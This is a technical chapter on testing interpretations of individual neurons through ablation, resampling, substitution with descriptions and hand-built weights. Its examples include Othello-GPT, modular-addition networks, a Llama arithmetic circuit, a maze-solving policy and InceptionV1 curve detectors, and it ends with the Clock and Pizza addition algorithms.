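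Most of the behaviour survived on any measure. Even for the 48 squares, the move kept more than 10% of its original probability in about two thirds of the target positions. Accuracy fell only from 99.995% to 99.8%, partly because of how it is measured. If a position has eight legal moves, a prediction counts as an error only when an illegal move is among the network's top eight. In one example, the logit for D1 fell from 8.56 to 4.05, which cut its probability to roughly 1% of what it was. The illegal moves were at 2.19, so D1 still ranked above them and the prediction counted as accurate. In another example, D1 fell to 1.61, below some illegal moves, and the prediction counted as an error.

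Accuracy understates the damage from switching neurons off, but the network still gave the move some probability, which needs explaining. Singh and colleagues infer that the network has other ways of predicting the move that don't rely on the neurons they identified. The test's design may also have contributed. They excluded positions with the control pattern, but each square has at least 15 patterns that make it legal, and any of the others could have been on the board. In that case, the move was legal and the network was right to keep predicting it.

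The controls also showed a real effect, about half the size of the target effect in average probability. Some of this may come from neurons that detect both patterns, since a fitted rule can join several patterns with "or". The experiment is good evidence that these groups of neurons contribute more to a move when their pattern is present, but it does not show that each neuron responds only to that pattern.

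A cruder test replaced the values of all neurons with an R² above 0.7, across several layers at once, with either zero or the average. Accuracy dropped sharply in both cases, most of all in layers 5 and 6. This shows that the neurons matter to the network, but the result would have been the same if all their descriptions had been wrong.

The 2024 study that found the 610 board-pattern neurons had already tested removing such neurons one at a time. In layers 3 to 6, removing one lowered the probability of its move by an average of 1.5%, while the other squares changed by an average of 0.03%. The second figure is a weak control because probabilities have to add up to 100%. If these are percentage points, a fall of 1.5 on one square forces an average rise of about 0.025 on the other 59. Individual squares could also have changed a lot in opposite directions without affecting that average.

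Their result for the last layer is more informative. Removing a pattern neuron there raised the probability of its move by an average of 15%. This confirmed what the outgoing weights had suggested, that these neurons lower the probability of legal moves.

### Removing a frequency

In the modular-addition network, the best-known ablations remove waves instead of neurons. Nanda and colleagues rewrote the logits for all 12,769 inputs as waves in the two input numbers, set some of the coefficients to zero, and turned the rest back into logits. Removing any one of the five key frequencies raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did not. When they kept only the 40 coefficients at the key frequencies, the loss fell by 70%, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸.

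Deleting nearly everything outside the five frequencies slightly improved the network's performance, evidently because the other waves had been interfering a little with the right answer. The improvement has no practical importance, since the network gives the right answer a probability above 99.9999% either way, but it shows that the network performs just as well without the deleted parts.

This ablation deletes a direction in the logits. Many neurons together produce the wave along that direction, and deleting it there leaves every neuron's activation unchanged. The result would be the same even if neuron 0 did not respond at frequency 42. The test therefore supports the account of how the whole network adds, but it supports claims about single neurons only when combined with other evidence linking them to a frequency.

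A second ablation is closer to a test of single neurons because it changes the 512 activations themselves. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the part of the activations along the ten directions that the outgoing weights use, two for each key frequency, the loss halved. When they removed only that part, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.7 from guessing evenly. Everything useful in the layer therefore lies along these ten directions, but the ablation doesn't show which neurons contribute to each.

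These experiments compare key frequencies with the rest, but removing any few frequencies might also lower a network's accuracy. *Grokking Can Be Steered* tests this on five of its networks that add modulo 31, comparing the frequencies that are strongest in the incoming weights with frequencies drawn at random from all 15 (20 draws for each network). Accuracy was 19% after removing the six strongest frequencies and 62% after removing six at random. Keeping only the six strongest gave 86%, compared with 40% for a random six.

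Removing any six frequencies does substantial damage, so without the control a reader might have attributed the entire loss of accuracy to the importance of the top six. The comparison understates the difference, because a random six contains two or three of the top six on average. The strongest frequencies still mattered more in every network whenever the number kept or removed was between 2 and 14.

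The same study also removed whole neurons, both from ordinary networks and from networks whose training spread the work more evenly over the 256 neurons of a layer. Both kinds use waves to do addition. At each step, the researchers removed the neuron whose removal lowered accuracy the most. Accuracy fell below 50% after 23 removals in the ordinary networks and after 61 in the others. The effect of removing a neuron therefore depends on how many others do the same computation, so a small effect doesn't refute a description of what the neuron does.

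### Neurons that add in a language model

Ablation also works on large language models, which have far more neurons and no complete table of inputs. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, works out which month comes six months after August. They concluded that it adds 6 and 8 in ordinary base ten, mostly in the neurons of layer 18, and then converts 14 to February.

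To find the neurons responsible, they first trained a method to locate a few directions that hold the answer. Copying the values along these directions from one prompt to a second makes the model give the first prompt's answer. They then looked for neurons in layer 18 whose outgoing weights point largely along those directions, and found 28, about 0.2% of the layer. The activations of these neurons rise and fall with the sum, in cycles of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100.

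In separate tests, Feucht and colleagues set every neuron in the layer outside the group of 28 to zero, set the 28 to zero, and reversed the sign of the 28 neurons' activations. Activations in this model can be strongly negative because each neuron multiplies two weighted sums together. The table shows accuracy for additions of numbers up to 100 and for calendar and clock questions within one cycle.

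| Task | Intact | Only the 28 kept | The 28 zeroed | Signs reversed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 20.4% | 14.3% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 14.6% | 8.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 16.3% | 4.2% |

Keeping only the 28 neurons tests whether they are enough for addition, while removing only those 28 tests whether the model needs them. If several groups of neurons could each do the addition, any one group would be enough by itself, but removing it would do little. Here the 28 are nearly enough within their layer, and without them the model gets only 24% of additions right. That is still far above chance, so other parts of the model must contribute.

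The table has no row for removing 28 randomly chosen neurons, the obvious control. The test that keeps only the 28 neurons being tested partly makes up for this. Removing the roughly 14,000 others lowered performance on addition by only 8 percentage points, so removing 28 of those is unlikely to lower it by 70.

Reversing the signs did more harm than zeroing because it gives the network wrong information instead of none. For example, if a neuron's wave has a cycle of 10 and peaks for sums ending in 4, the reversed wave peaks for sums ending in 9.

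Two of the 28 neurons have a cycle of 2, so they distinguish odd sums from even ones. When Feucht and colleagues zeroed only these two, probability moved from the right answer to the neighbouring numbers, which have the opposite parity. This specific error is stronger evidence for a description than a general loss of accuracy would be, because few other hypotheses predict it.

The list of 28 neurons is probably incomplete. Feucht and colleagues chose the cut-off for the outgoing weights by eye. When they kept only those 28 neurons, most of the errors involved large numbers, which suggests they missed some neurons with long cycles.

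### Moving the cheese

Ablating a neuron shows how the network behaves without it. Setting the neuron's value tests a stronger prediction, that the network will behave as if the neuron's description were true. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tried this on a network that moves a mouse through mazes towards a piece of cheese. An earlier team had trained the network on mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

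A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each with a 16-by-16 grid of activations. The curve researchers would count each channel as one neuron, applied at many positions. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels whose positive activations marked the location of the cheese.

They tested the 11 channels by resampling. In 200 mazes, they replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze and checked whether the mouse's most likely move changed at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide. The move changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had its cheese somewhere else, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place, which was the control. The control figure should have been close to zero if the channels carried only the cheese's location, so they must also carry some other information about the maze.

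Mini and colleagues then set one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in channel 55, to 5.5. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the matching part of the maze, though this did not work for every location. To measure how well it worked, they removed the cheese and calculated the probability of each step on the direct path to the target. The typical probability per step, averaged over all target squares in 13-by-13 mazes, was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. The difference compounds with each step, so a ten-step path has a probability of about 1.3% at the first rate and 2.6% at the second.

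Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese outside the 11 channels.

Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, swapped the values of two features in a transformer that plays Othello on a six-by-six board. The features were directions from a learned dictionary, used in place of the model's neurons. One was active when the latest move was on square 32, and the other when it was on square 18. After a move on 32, the swap reduced the total probability of moves that are legal only after 32 from 12.7% to 0.2%, and raised the probability of the one move legal only after 18 from 0.05% to 14.1%. This result comes from one position in one game, and it concerns directions rather than single neurons.

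### Neurons that seem to compensate

A common objection to ablation is that the rest of the network may compensate for whatever the researcher removes. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer in a language model, another attention layer's effect grew. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) finds the same behaviour after removing single attention heads, though the compensation is incomplete and varies a great deal. It also traces part of the compensation to a small set of neurons that normally erase what earlier components have written. If compensation is widespread, removing an important neuron could have little visible effect.

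Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of this apparent repair occurs because later neurons were already offsetting earlier ones before the intervention. Suppose neuron A adds 4 to the logit of the right answer, and a later neuron B subtracts 0.75 for every unit that A adds. B then contributes −3, and their combined contribution is 1. If a researcher zeroes A, B's contribution rises from −3 to 0, so the logit falls by only 1 instead of 4. B appears to have supplied the missing 3, but it has followed the same rule throughout.

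If the researcher weakened A step by step, a real backup would start to contribute only once A's signal became too weak, whereas B's contribution changes linearly. The researcher cannot distinguish the two with a single ablation because it measures only one point.

Ahmad and colleagues took measurements at several points in four language models that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the strength and sign of these core neurons' signal (the dose) and measured the contributions of 81 later neurons and directions, chosen because their outgoing weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsity. For 68 of the 81, a straight line relating contribution to dose had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 opposed the core neurons. Lines fitted at doses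 of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the responses at the half doses with a typical error of 9% of the response's range. In the Gemma model, one neuron's contribution rose from −2.1 to 3.9 as the researchers weakened and then reversed the core signal.

This is good evidence for standing opposition in that task. It does not rule out backups elsewhere, since the researchers examined only neurons and directions linked to truth and falsity. The other 16 of the 68 reinforced the core neurons. Removing a core neuron also removes their support, so the measured effect of ablating it includes some of their effect.

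Compensation mainly makes negative results about neurons hard to interpret. It may partly explain why moves kept so much of their probability in Singh and colleagues' experiment. It does not explain their positive result well, because it would have to hide the damage much more often in the control positions than in the target positions. The modular-addition network has no neurons after the 512, so nothing later can compensate.

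Compensation can also make a result depend on which layer is edited. Zhang zeroed nine features in layer 4 that track whether the opponent has a disc on square 8. The probability of a move that would be legal only without that disc rose from 0.02% to 7.37%, while zeroing an unrelated feature had no effect. The same edit in layers 2 and 3 changed almost nothing. Either later layers recomputed the board, or layers 2 and 3 also held the information in other features, and Zhang could not tell which.

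### Combinations that never occur

Another objection is that an intervention can put the network into a state that no input would produce, and its behaviour in that state may reveal little about how it normally works. This can happen even when each neuron's value occurs naturally on its own. Resampling neuron 2 from (0, 4, 0) gave it an activation of 4 while neuron 1 stayed at 3, but no allowed input can raise neuron 2 above 2.5 when neuron 1 is at 3. Setting neuron 2 to zero is safer in this network, since it can be zero at any activation of neuron 1.

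*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that a wide range of intervention methods put models into internal states that don't occur naturally. If later layers respond to an unnatural state just as they would to a nearby natural one, the conclusion still holds. But an unnatural state can also activate part of the model that is normally dormant, and the output may then change exactly as the hypothesis predicts, but for a different reason. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) deliberately creates this situation by giving a model extra pathways that have no effect on ordinary prompts. The researchers know which interventions depend on these pathways, so they can score methods for detecting the problem.

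This objection is more serious for some results than for others. Setting thousands of Llama's neurons to zero at once is certainly unnatural and could easily have explained a failure, but it doesn't explain how the model still got 86% of additions right. Othello-GPT's pattern neurons are usually close to zero when their pattern is absent, so zeroing a few of them is a mild change.

Results from forced values are more open to doubt, because the model may not normally produce those values. Mini and colleagues tuned the value of 5.5 by hand on one maze, although their resampling test, which used activations from real mazes, also supports the claim about the cheese. Feucht and colleagues tried to steer Llama towards chosen sums along the wave directions and had to make the waves ten times as strong as normal. Even then, steering worked well for some prompts and largely failed for "Three months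 after January". A successful edit at that strength shows that the directions can control the answer, but not that they do so at their usual values.

Varying the dose helps with this problem too. In Ahmad and colleagues' experiments, the responses changed linearly while the core neurons stayed between their values for the true and the false statement. Beyond that range the responses levelled off, so forcing a single large value would have given a misleading estimate of how strongly the neurons normally affect one another.

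## Replacing a neuron with its description or building it by hand

A substitution test sets a neuron's activation to the value its description predicts, rather than one the researcher chooses. For each input, the researcher works out the predicted activation, puts it in place of the real one, and runs the later layers. If the description is right, the output should hardly change.

Replacing a neuron with its description is a stricter test than deleting it, because the description has to supply a good enough value on every input. The result of a deletion doesn't depend on what the researcher thinks the neuron detects. Mean ablation amounts to substituting the least informative description possible, one that predicts the same activation every time, so it is a natural baseline.

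Neuron 2 of the toy network, whose activation is ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃), shows the difference. One description is "it detects a high x₂", which we can turn into a prediction by using x₂ as the predicted activation. Another is "it fires when x₂ exceeds x₁ + x₃", for which we can predict 2.33 when the condition holds and zero otherwise. The value 2.33 is the neuron's average activation over the three listed inputs that made it fire.

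| Input | Real activation | Real choice | Choice using x₂ | Choice using the on-off rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 4, 1) | 2 | Class 2 | Class 2 | Class 2 |
| (1, 3, 1) | 1 | Class 2 | Class 2 | Class 2 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0 | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 1 |
| (4, 4, 4) | 0 | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 1 |
| (3, 4, 0) | 1 | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 2 |

For every possible input, the on-off rule correctly predicts whether the neuron fires, so its F1 score is perfect. The rule still fails on (3, 4, 0), where the neuron fires too weakly to outweigh neuron 1.

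Besides passing the test, the description has to be much simpler than the activations it replaces, because a table of the neuron's recorded activations would pass perfectly without explaining what the neuron does.

### Polynomials in place of 433 neurons

The polynomials for the modular-addition network meet that condition, since each has at most 15 coefficients and predicts 12,769 activations. Nanda and colleagues replaced the 433 neurons that a single frequency fitted well with their polynomials and left the other 79 unchanged. The loss rose by 3%, from 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.48 × 10⁻⁷, and accuracy did not change.

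A percentage change in such a small loss is hard to interpret. When a network is almost certain of the right answer, its loss is roughly the total probability it gives to wrong answers, so that probability rose from about 2.41 to 2.48 in ten million. The change in logits is also tiny. If the 112 wrong answers all had the same logit, a loss of 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ would mean that the right answer's logit was about 20 higher than theirs. A 3% rise in the loss would reduce that difference by about 0.03.

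For comparison, removing the ten directions that the outgoing weights use raised the loss to 5.27, about 22 million times its original value. The polynomials evidently preserve nearly everything that matters in those directions. A closer baseline would be the loss with the same 433 neurons set to their averages, which would show how well the 79 untouched neurons can perform without them. The loss is also an average over inputs, so lower loss on some pairs could hide higher loss on others.

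### When the description does better than the network

Nanda and colleagues then kept only the parts of each activation that follow the cosine and sine of the sum a + b at the key frequencies. The loss fell by 77%, to 5.54 × 10⁻⁸. If all the wrong answers had equal logits, the right answer's logit lead would grow from about 20 to 21.5.

This is surprising because a neuron's activation depends on much more than the sum. The five-neuron network that adds modulo 7 shows how discarding everything except the dependence on the sum can help. The table gives the logits for three pairs that sum to 3, before and after the same restriction.

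| Input | Logit for 3, full activations | Highest other logit | Logit for 3, sum terms only | Highest other logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| (0, 3) | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| (5, 5) | 1.02 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.43 |

With the full activations, the right answer's lead depends on the difference a − b, so it is large for some pairs and small for others. The restriction gives all three pairs the same lead, which raises the hardest pair's lead and lowers the other two. The probability of a wrong answer grows exponentially as the lead shrinks, so in a confident network the hardest pairs account for most of the loss, and increasing their leads lowers the average loss. Nanda and colleagues' network combines the numbers in a more complicated way, but the improvement probably has a similar cause.

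A description that outperforms the network must differ from it somewhere. The 77% improvement is good evidence that the network gets its answers from the sum terms, but it is not evidence that those terms describe when the neurons fire, which they do badly. The full polynomials describe the neurons better, even though the loss was higher with them.

The same trade-off appears when a formula replaces the whole network. Nanda and colleagues approximated all 1.44 million logits (113 for each of 12,769 pairs) as a sum of the five waves cos(w_k(a + b − c)), each with one fitted coefficient. The formula explained 95% of the variance in the logits and lowered the loss to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. But it gives the correct answer the same lead over the other answers for every pair of numbers, so it can't predict which additions are hardest for the network. Those differences in difficulty are part of the 5% of the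 variance that the formula doesn't explain.

### Decision trees in place of Othello-GPT's neurons

A measure that counts any departure from the original network, for better or worse, avoids this problem. Singh and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence along with accuracy when they substituted decision trees for Othello-GPT's neurons. If p(m) is the original probability of a move m and q(m) is its probability after the substitution, the divergence is

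KL = Σ p(m) · ln[p(m) / q(m)], summed over all moves

The KL divergence is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose a position has eight equally likely legal moves, and a substitution cuts one of them to 1% of its original probability and divides the removed probability equally among the other seven. Accuracy may not change, but the KL divergence would be 0.46.

Singh and colleagues replaced neurons with their trees wherever the tree had an R² above 0.7. They did this in the first N layers together, then in the last N layers, for different values of N. They left out the last layer, layer 7, which seems to clean up the final output in ways that simple rules don't capture. With the trees in place, accuracy stayed high and the KL divergence low, whereas setting the same neurons to zero or to their averages had sharply reduced accuracy.

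The trees restored most of what mean ablation destroyed, so they must supply much of the information that the later layers need. A harder comparison would give each neuron a tree fitted to a different neuron, to test whether the network needs the right rule or only values that vary naturally.

The substitution spanned whole layers but did not replace every neuron in them. In layer 5, it replaced 913 neurons and left 1,135 unchanged, so the test can't show that a layer of rules alone would play legal moves.

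The trees also had an advantage over the neurons they replaced. Each tree received the true board, calculated by a separate program, whereas a neuron depends on what the earlier layers have computed. An error in those layers about a disc would not affect the tree. The substitution therefore tests the step from board to activation, but not how the network obtains the board. Singh and colleagues also trained trees on the network's own board information, read with probes, and these fitted the neurons about as well. Using them in the substitution would have been a fairer test.

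Correlations between squares could also have led the trees to test the wrong ones. To check this, Singh and colleagues used probes to identify the features that each neuron's weights match, then compared them with the most important features in its tree. The trees agreed with the weights more than lasso regression or RIPPER did.

### A curve detector with hand-set weights

Polynomials and trees still have to be fitted to the neuron's recorded activations. Someone who understands how a neuron works should also be able to build one without fitting anything. Olah and colleagues did this for InceptionV1's curve neurons by setting every weight by hand. They call it a "cleanroom reimplementation", a term from software engineering for rewriting a program from a description of how it works, without copying its code.

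The design follows a pattern read from the trained weights, where earlier line and curve detectors excite a curve neuron wherever they match a piece of its curve. In a much smaller invented example of this design, an image has three positions (left, middle and right), each with detectors for rising, flat and falling lines. To detect an arch, a neuron gets a weight of 1 from "rising" on the left, "flat" in the middle and "falling" on the right. It also gets a weight of −1 from "falling" on the left and "rising" on the right, which are the ends of an upside-down arch.

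| Shape | Left, middle, right | Pre-activation | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arch | Rising, flat, falling | 3 | 3 |
| Horizontal line | Flat, flat, flat | 1 | 1 |
| Rising line | Rising, rising, rising | 0 | 0 |
| Upside-down arch | Falling, flat, rising | −1 | 0 |

Even this crude neuron responds strongly to its preferred curve and weakly to a straight line at the right angle, and the opposite curve suppresses it. The researchers had observed all three behaviors in 3b:379, and here they follow from how the neuron is built.

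*Curve Circuits* compares the full hand-built network with InceptionV1 by showing drawn curves to both. The artificial neurons respond approximately as the natural ones do over a range of radii and orientations. This is strong evidence that the proposed method is sufficient to detect curves in roughly the way InceptionV1 does, because the artificial neurons would probably have failed if the researchers had misunderstood an essential step.

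The comparison is less informative about purity, or whether a neuron responds only to curves. The hand-built neurons were built to have no second trigger. If a natural curve neuron also responded weakly to some texture, its responses to drawn curves could still match theirs. The many small weights in InceptionV1 that Olah and colleagues could not explain might produce such a difference. Comparing the two sets of neurons on ordinary photographs would be more likely to reveal it.

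Matching responses to drawings also doesn't show that the artificial neurons could replace the natural ones. To test that, a researcher would have to swap them into InceptionV1 and check whether it still classified photographs correctly. The later layers might depend on details that a simple design leaves out, such as the slight preference for different colours on the two sides of a curve.

### Weights from a formula

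For modular addition, it is possible to write down all the weights and prove that they work. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, did this for a network with one layer of neurons that square their pre-activations instead of applying ReLU. Leaving out constant factors, neuron k has these weights:

- from the first number a: cos(2πka/p + φ_k)
- from the second number b: cos(2πkb/p + χ_k)
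- to the answer c: cos(2πkc/p + φ_k + χ_k)

The phases φ_k and χ_k are random, but the output phase has to be their sum. If the two input phases are equal, the output phase is double the input phase, as in the networks that Yip and colleagues studied.

To see why this works, write A and B for the expressions inside the first two cosines. The neuron's activation is

(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½ cos 2A + ½ cos 2B + cos(A − B) + cos(A + B)

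Only the last term is useful. Multiplying it by the output weight gives two waves, one of which is ½ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), where the random phases have cancelled out. When c is the right answer, this wave equals ½ for every neuron, so N neurons contribute N/2. When c is wrong, the contributions from different frequencies cancel.

All the other terms still contain random phases, so they partly cancel and sum to only about √N. With 100 neurons, the right answer gets 50 from the useful term, and the noise is about 10. With 10,000 neurons, the figures are 5,000 and 100. The solution is approximate, but it improves as the network gets wider.

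Gromov trained the same kind of network and found that it learned waves whose phases approximately satisfy the required relation. The trained networks reached perfect accuracy with fewer neurons than the formula needs, because training can adjust the phases to cancel the noise better than random phases do. In experiments, Gromov's weights also work with ReLU if the network is wider, but Gromov does not prove this.

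He and colleagues avoid the random noise by assuming that every frequency has the same number of squaring neurons and that their phases balance exactly. In their network, both numbers go through the same weights, and the calculation predicts false peaks at 2a and 2b. For 1 + 2 modulo 23, the logits are proportional to 10.5 for the right answer, 4.75 for 2 and 4, and −1 for everything else. The calculation therefore predicts which wrong answers should rank next, as well as that the right answer should rank first.

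A formula for one task may not carry over to a similar one. Gromov's weights need only a small change to compute a² + b², but for (a + b)² they give the right answer about half the time. This is because a number usually has two square roots or none in modular arithmetic, and the formula uses only one. For multiplication, Gromov trained a network but found no formula for its weights.

The network in *Assign and Add* reads assignments such as "b = 17" and then adds numbers or variables modulo 59. Its neuron 70 matches Gromov's formula, a sum of two cosines, at frequency 11. Gromov wrote down the formula years before anyone trained the network, so matching it to the neuron involves choosing only a frequency, phases and a scale.

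This result comes from one neuron in one training run, and it concerns what makes the neuron fire, not its outgoing weights. In a separate test of the whole layer of 512 neurons, the researchers replaced the layer's normal input with the sum of two fixed lists of numbers, one for each number to be added. The layer and the output weights then got all but two of the 3,481 possible pairs right (99.94%). The neurons can therefore do the addition without any other information from the sentence.

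### Whether training has to produce such neurons

A formula shows that single-frequency neurons can add, but not that training will find them. He and colleagues explain why it often does. A neuron's random starting weights contain every frequency. For each one, let α be its strength in the incoming weights, β its strength in the outgoing weights, and D the mismatch between the output phase and double the input phase. Early in training, these change approximately as follows:

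- dα/dt = 2pαβ cos D
- dβ/dt = pα² cos D
- dD/dt = −p(4β − α²/β) sin D

No other frequency appears in these equations, so the frequencies grow independently. Growth is fastest when D is zero, and a frequency shrinks while its mismatch is more than 90 degrees.

Under the equations, a small lead in strength also becomes a large one, because a frequency's growth rate rises faster than its strength. Suppose two perfectly aligned frequencies have the same ratio of α to β (√2), and one starts 20% stronger. By the time the stronger one has grown 25-fold, the other has grown only fivefold, so the stronger one is now six times as strong. If the starting strengths are equal, the frequency with the smallest mismatch outgrows the others.

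In He and colleagues' experiments with 512 ReLU neurons and addition modulo 23, every neuron ended up with a single frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11 frequencies. The main proofs are narrower than the experiments because they assume neurons that square their input, very small starting weights and training on every pair of numbers, and they describe only the early stage of training.

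*Probability-Signature Dynamics* objects that this analysis assumes waves without explaining where they come from. The paper derives them from the training data. If we fix the first number at a, the answer is always a places further round the circle than the second number b. Shifting a wave changes its phase but not its frequency, so in the leading terms of the training equations each frequency affects only itself. A shift would mix most other patterns of weights with one another.

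The same paper attributes more of the selection to weight decay, because a frequency survives the decay only if it starts growing quickly enough. In its experiments, most neurons shrank towards zero, and the few that grew had one dominant frequency. Without weight decay, the network learned every training example, including some with deliberately wrong labels, but got none of the unseen pairs right. Gromov's networks, however, learned to add without weight decay. They squared their pre-activations and used a different loss, so the need for weight decay seems to depend on the details of training.

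*A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) proves that a neuron does not always settle on one frequency. The network has a single ReLU neuron and is trained on every pair of numbers without weight decay. The starting weights make the neuron fire only for the pair (0, 0), and its outgoing weights make the right answer, 0, less likely than the others. Training can fix this by reducing the activation or by correcting the outgoing weights, and it does both at once.

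Let s be the neuron's activation for (0, 0), and let g be the amount by which its outgoing weights favour each wrong answer over the right one. Memana shows that g² − ps²/(2(p − 1)) stays constant while the neuron is active. For addition modulo 5 (p = 5), if s and g both start at 1, the constant is 1 − 5/8 = 0.375. When s reaches zero, g is still √0.375, or about 0.61, so the outgoing weights still favour the wrong answers. From then on, the neuron fires for no input, so training no longer changes any of its weights.

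This dead neuron's weight for the number 0 differs from its weights for all the other numbers, which are equal. A list with one exceptional entry contains every frequency equally, so each of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies has a share of 2/(p − 1). That share is 1/2 for modulo 5 and would be 1/56 for modulo 113.

In an appendix developed with GPT-5.6 Sol, an AI model from OpenAI, Memana describes a neuron that fails without dying. It fires more and more strongly for (0, 0) and memorises that one answer, again with equal shares of every frequency. For any prime p of at least 5, both outcomes have a positive probability when the starting weights are random.

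That probability may be tiny, though. A neuron with random weights typically fires for about half of all pairs, so it is extremely unlikely to start out firing for exactly one of the 12,769. The proof does not establish how often more typical starts fail. It also doesn't cover softplus (a smoothed ReLU that never reaches zero), training on small batches, or Adam, the basis for the AdamW training method used by both Nanda and colleagues and He and colleagues.

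The counterexample doesn't contradict He and colleagues' proofs, because a neuron that squares its pre-activation can't become inactive over a whole range of inputs. It also doesn't show what happens in wide networks. A single neuron could never learn the full addition table, but a layer of 512 neurons can lose some and still add correctly.

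## Cases where further evidence changed the explanation

A layer of single-frequency neurons can add numbers in more than one way. Nanda and colleagues concluded that their network multiplies waves together to get the cosine and sine of the sum. Such neurons also appear in networks that seem to add without this multiplication, so a researcher could describe every neuron correctly and still be wrong about how the neurons work together.

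### Clock and Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add modulo 59. They found a new method, which they called the Pizza, and they called Nanda and colleagues' method the Clock. Both methods begin by placing each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w is 2πk/p for frequency k, as before.

The Clock adds the two angles. The network stores each point as a cosine and a sine, so it needs products of the two inputs:

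cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

A similar formula gives the sine. Attention heads can compute these products because they multiply what they copy by a strength that depends on the input. The result is a point on the circle at the angle of the sum, and each answer c gets a logit of cos(w(a + b − c)).

The Pizza method takes the midpoint between the two points, which requires only addition. The table compares the methods for addition modulo 7 at frequency 1, using the three earlier pairs that sum to 3.

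| Input | Angles of the two numbers | Clock: their sum | Pizza: direction of the midpoint | Pizza: distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 51° and 103° | 154° | 77° | 0.90 |
| (0, 3) | 0° and 154° | 154° | 77° | 0.22 |
| (5, 5) | 257° and 257° | 154° | 257° | 1.00 |

The three midpoints lie on one line through the centre, two on one side and one on the other. Every answer has its own line, and the regions around these lines look like slices of pizza. To find the right line, the network has to double the midpoint's angle, since 77° and 257° both double to 154°. ReLU neurons can do this because two of them make an absolute value, and |cos t| − |sin t| is always within 0.17 of cos 2t. The logit for answer c is then approximately

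|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. The five-neuron network described earlier is therefore a Pizza, and its logits for 3 (0.92, 0.23 and 1.02) are almost proportional to the distances in the table.

The Pizza algorithm fails when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, 3 + 9 makes 12 and 4 + 10 makes 2, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the midpoint doesn't distinguish the two sums. An odd modulus has no exactly opposite numbers, but nearly opposite ones still produce a weak signal. Networks get round this by using several frequencies, since two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

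### Two tests to tell them apart

Zhong and colleagues compared a transformer with ordinary attention to one with attention fixed to copy equally from both numbers, so that the attention could not multiply them.

Their first test, gradient symmetry, compares how a logit responds to a small change in the stored point for a with how it responds to a small change in the point for b. The responses are identical in a Pizza, because the network adds the points before doing anything else, whereas in a Clock the effect of changing one point depends on where the other is. For an ideal Clock with one frequency, the cosine similarity of the two responses is cos(w(a − b)), which averages zero over all pairs. Zhong and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.99 with fixed attention and 0.33 with ordinary attention.

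The other test is whether the right answer's logit depends on a − b. Zhong and colleagues divided the logit's variation among pairs with the same difference by its variation over all pairs. An ideal Pizza scores zero because pairs with the same difference get the same logit. The network with fixed attention scored 0.17, and the one with ordinary attention scored 0.85.

They also restricted each network to one circle at a time. The network with fixed attention then failed completely at particular values of a − b, as the Pizza predicts, and its overall accuracy was 32.8%. With three circles it reached 91.4%, while the ordinary network reached 100%. In the single-circle runs, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the fixed-attention network's logits. The Clock formula explained about 75%, which might have seemed a reasonable fit without the Pizza formula for comparison.

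When Zhong and colleagues gradually varied the strength of attention, networks changed quite sharply from one method to the other, and wider networks needed stronger attention before they became Clocks. Some networks seemed to combine the two methods. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clean circles, so neither method describes most of them. Zhong and colleagues concluded that small changes in design or starting weights can lead to qualitatively different algorithms.

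### Whether the two are one mechanism

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both methods follow the same plan, modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, a whole number from 0 to 14 is determined by its remainders after division by 3 and 5. If the remainders are 2 and 4, the number must be 14. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, and only one number is in both sets.

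A prime modulus such as 59 cannot be split up like this. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks instead use looser sets, each containing the numbers that a neuron's wave places close together. Each frequency narrows down the answer, and several together single it out, much as frequency 35 ruled out an answer that almost fit frequency 14. They found that networks that add modulo 66, which is not prime, tended to use frequencies that match exact sets.

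They also report that first-layer neurons in all the designs they tested have nearly the same pre-activation, a wave in a plus a wave in b. Nanda and colleagues' formulas also contained products of waves, partly because the formulas describe activations, and ReLU creates products even when the pre-activation has none.

The plan is general enough that two networks could both follow it but calculate the sum differently. McCracken and colleagues accept this, and compare Clock and Pizza to different programs for one algorithm. They treat the distinction between the two as a detail rather than refuting it.

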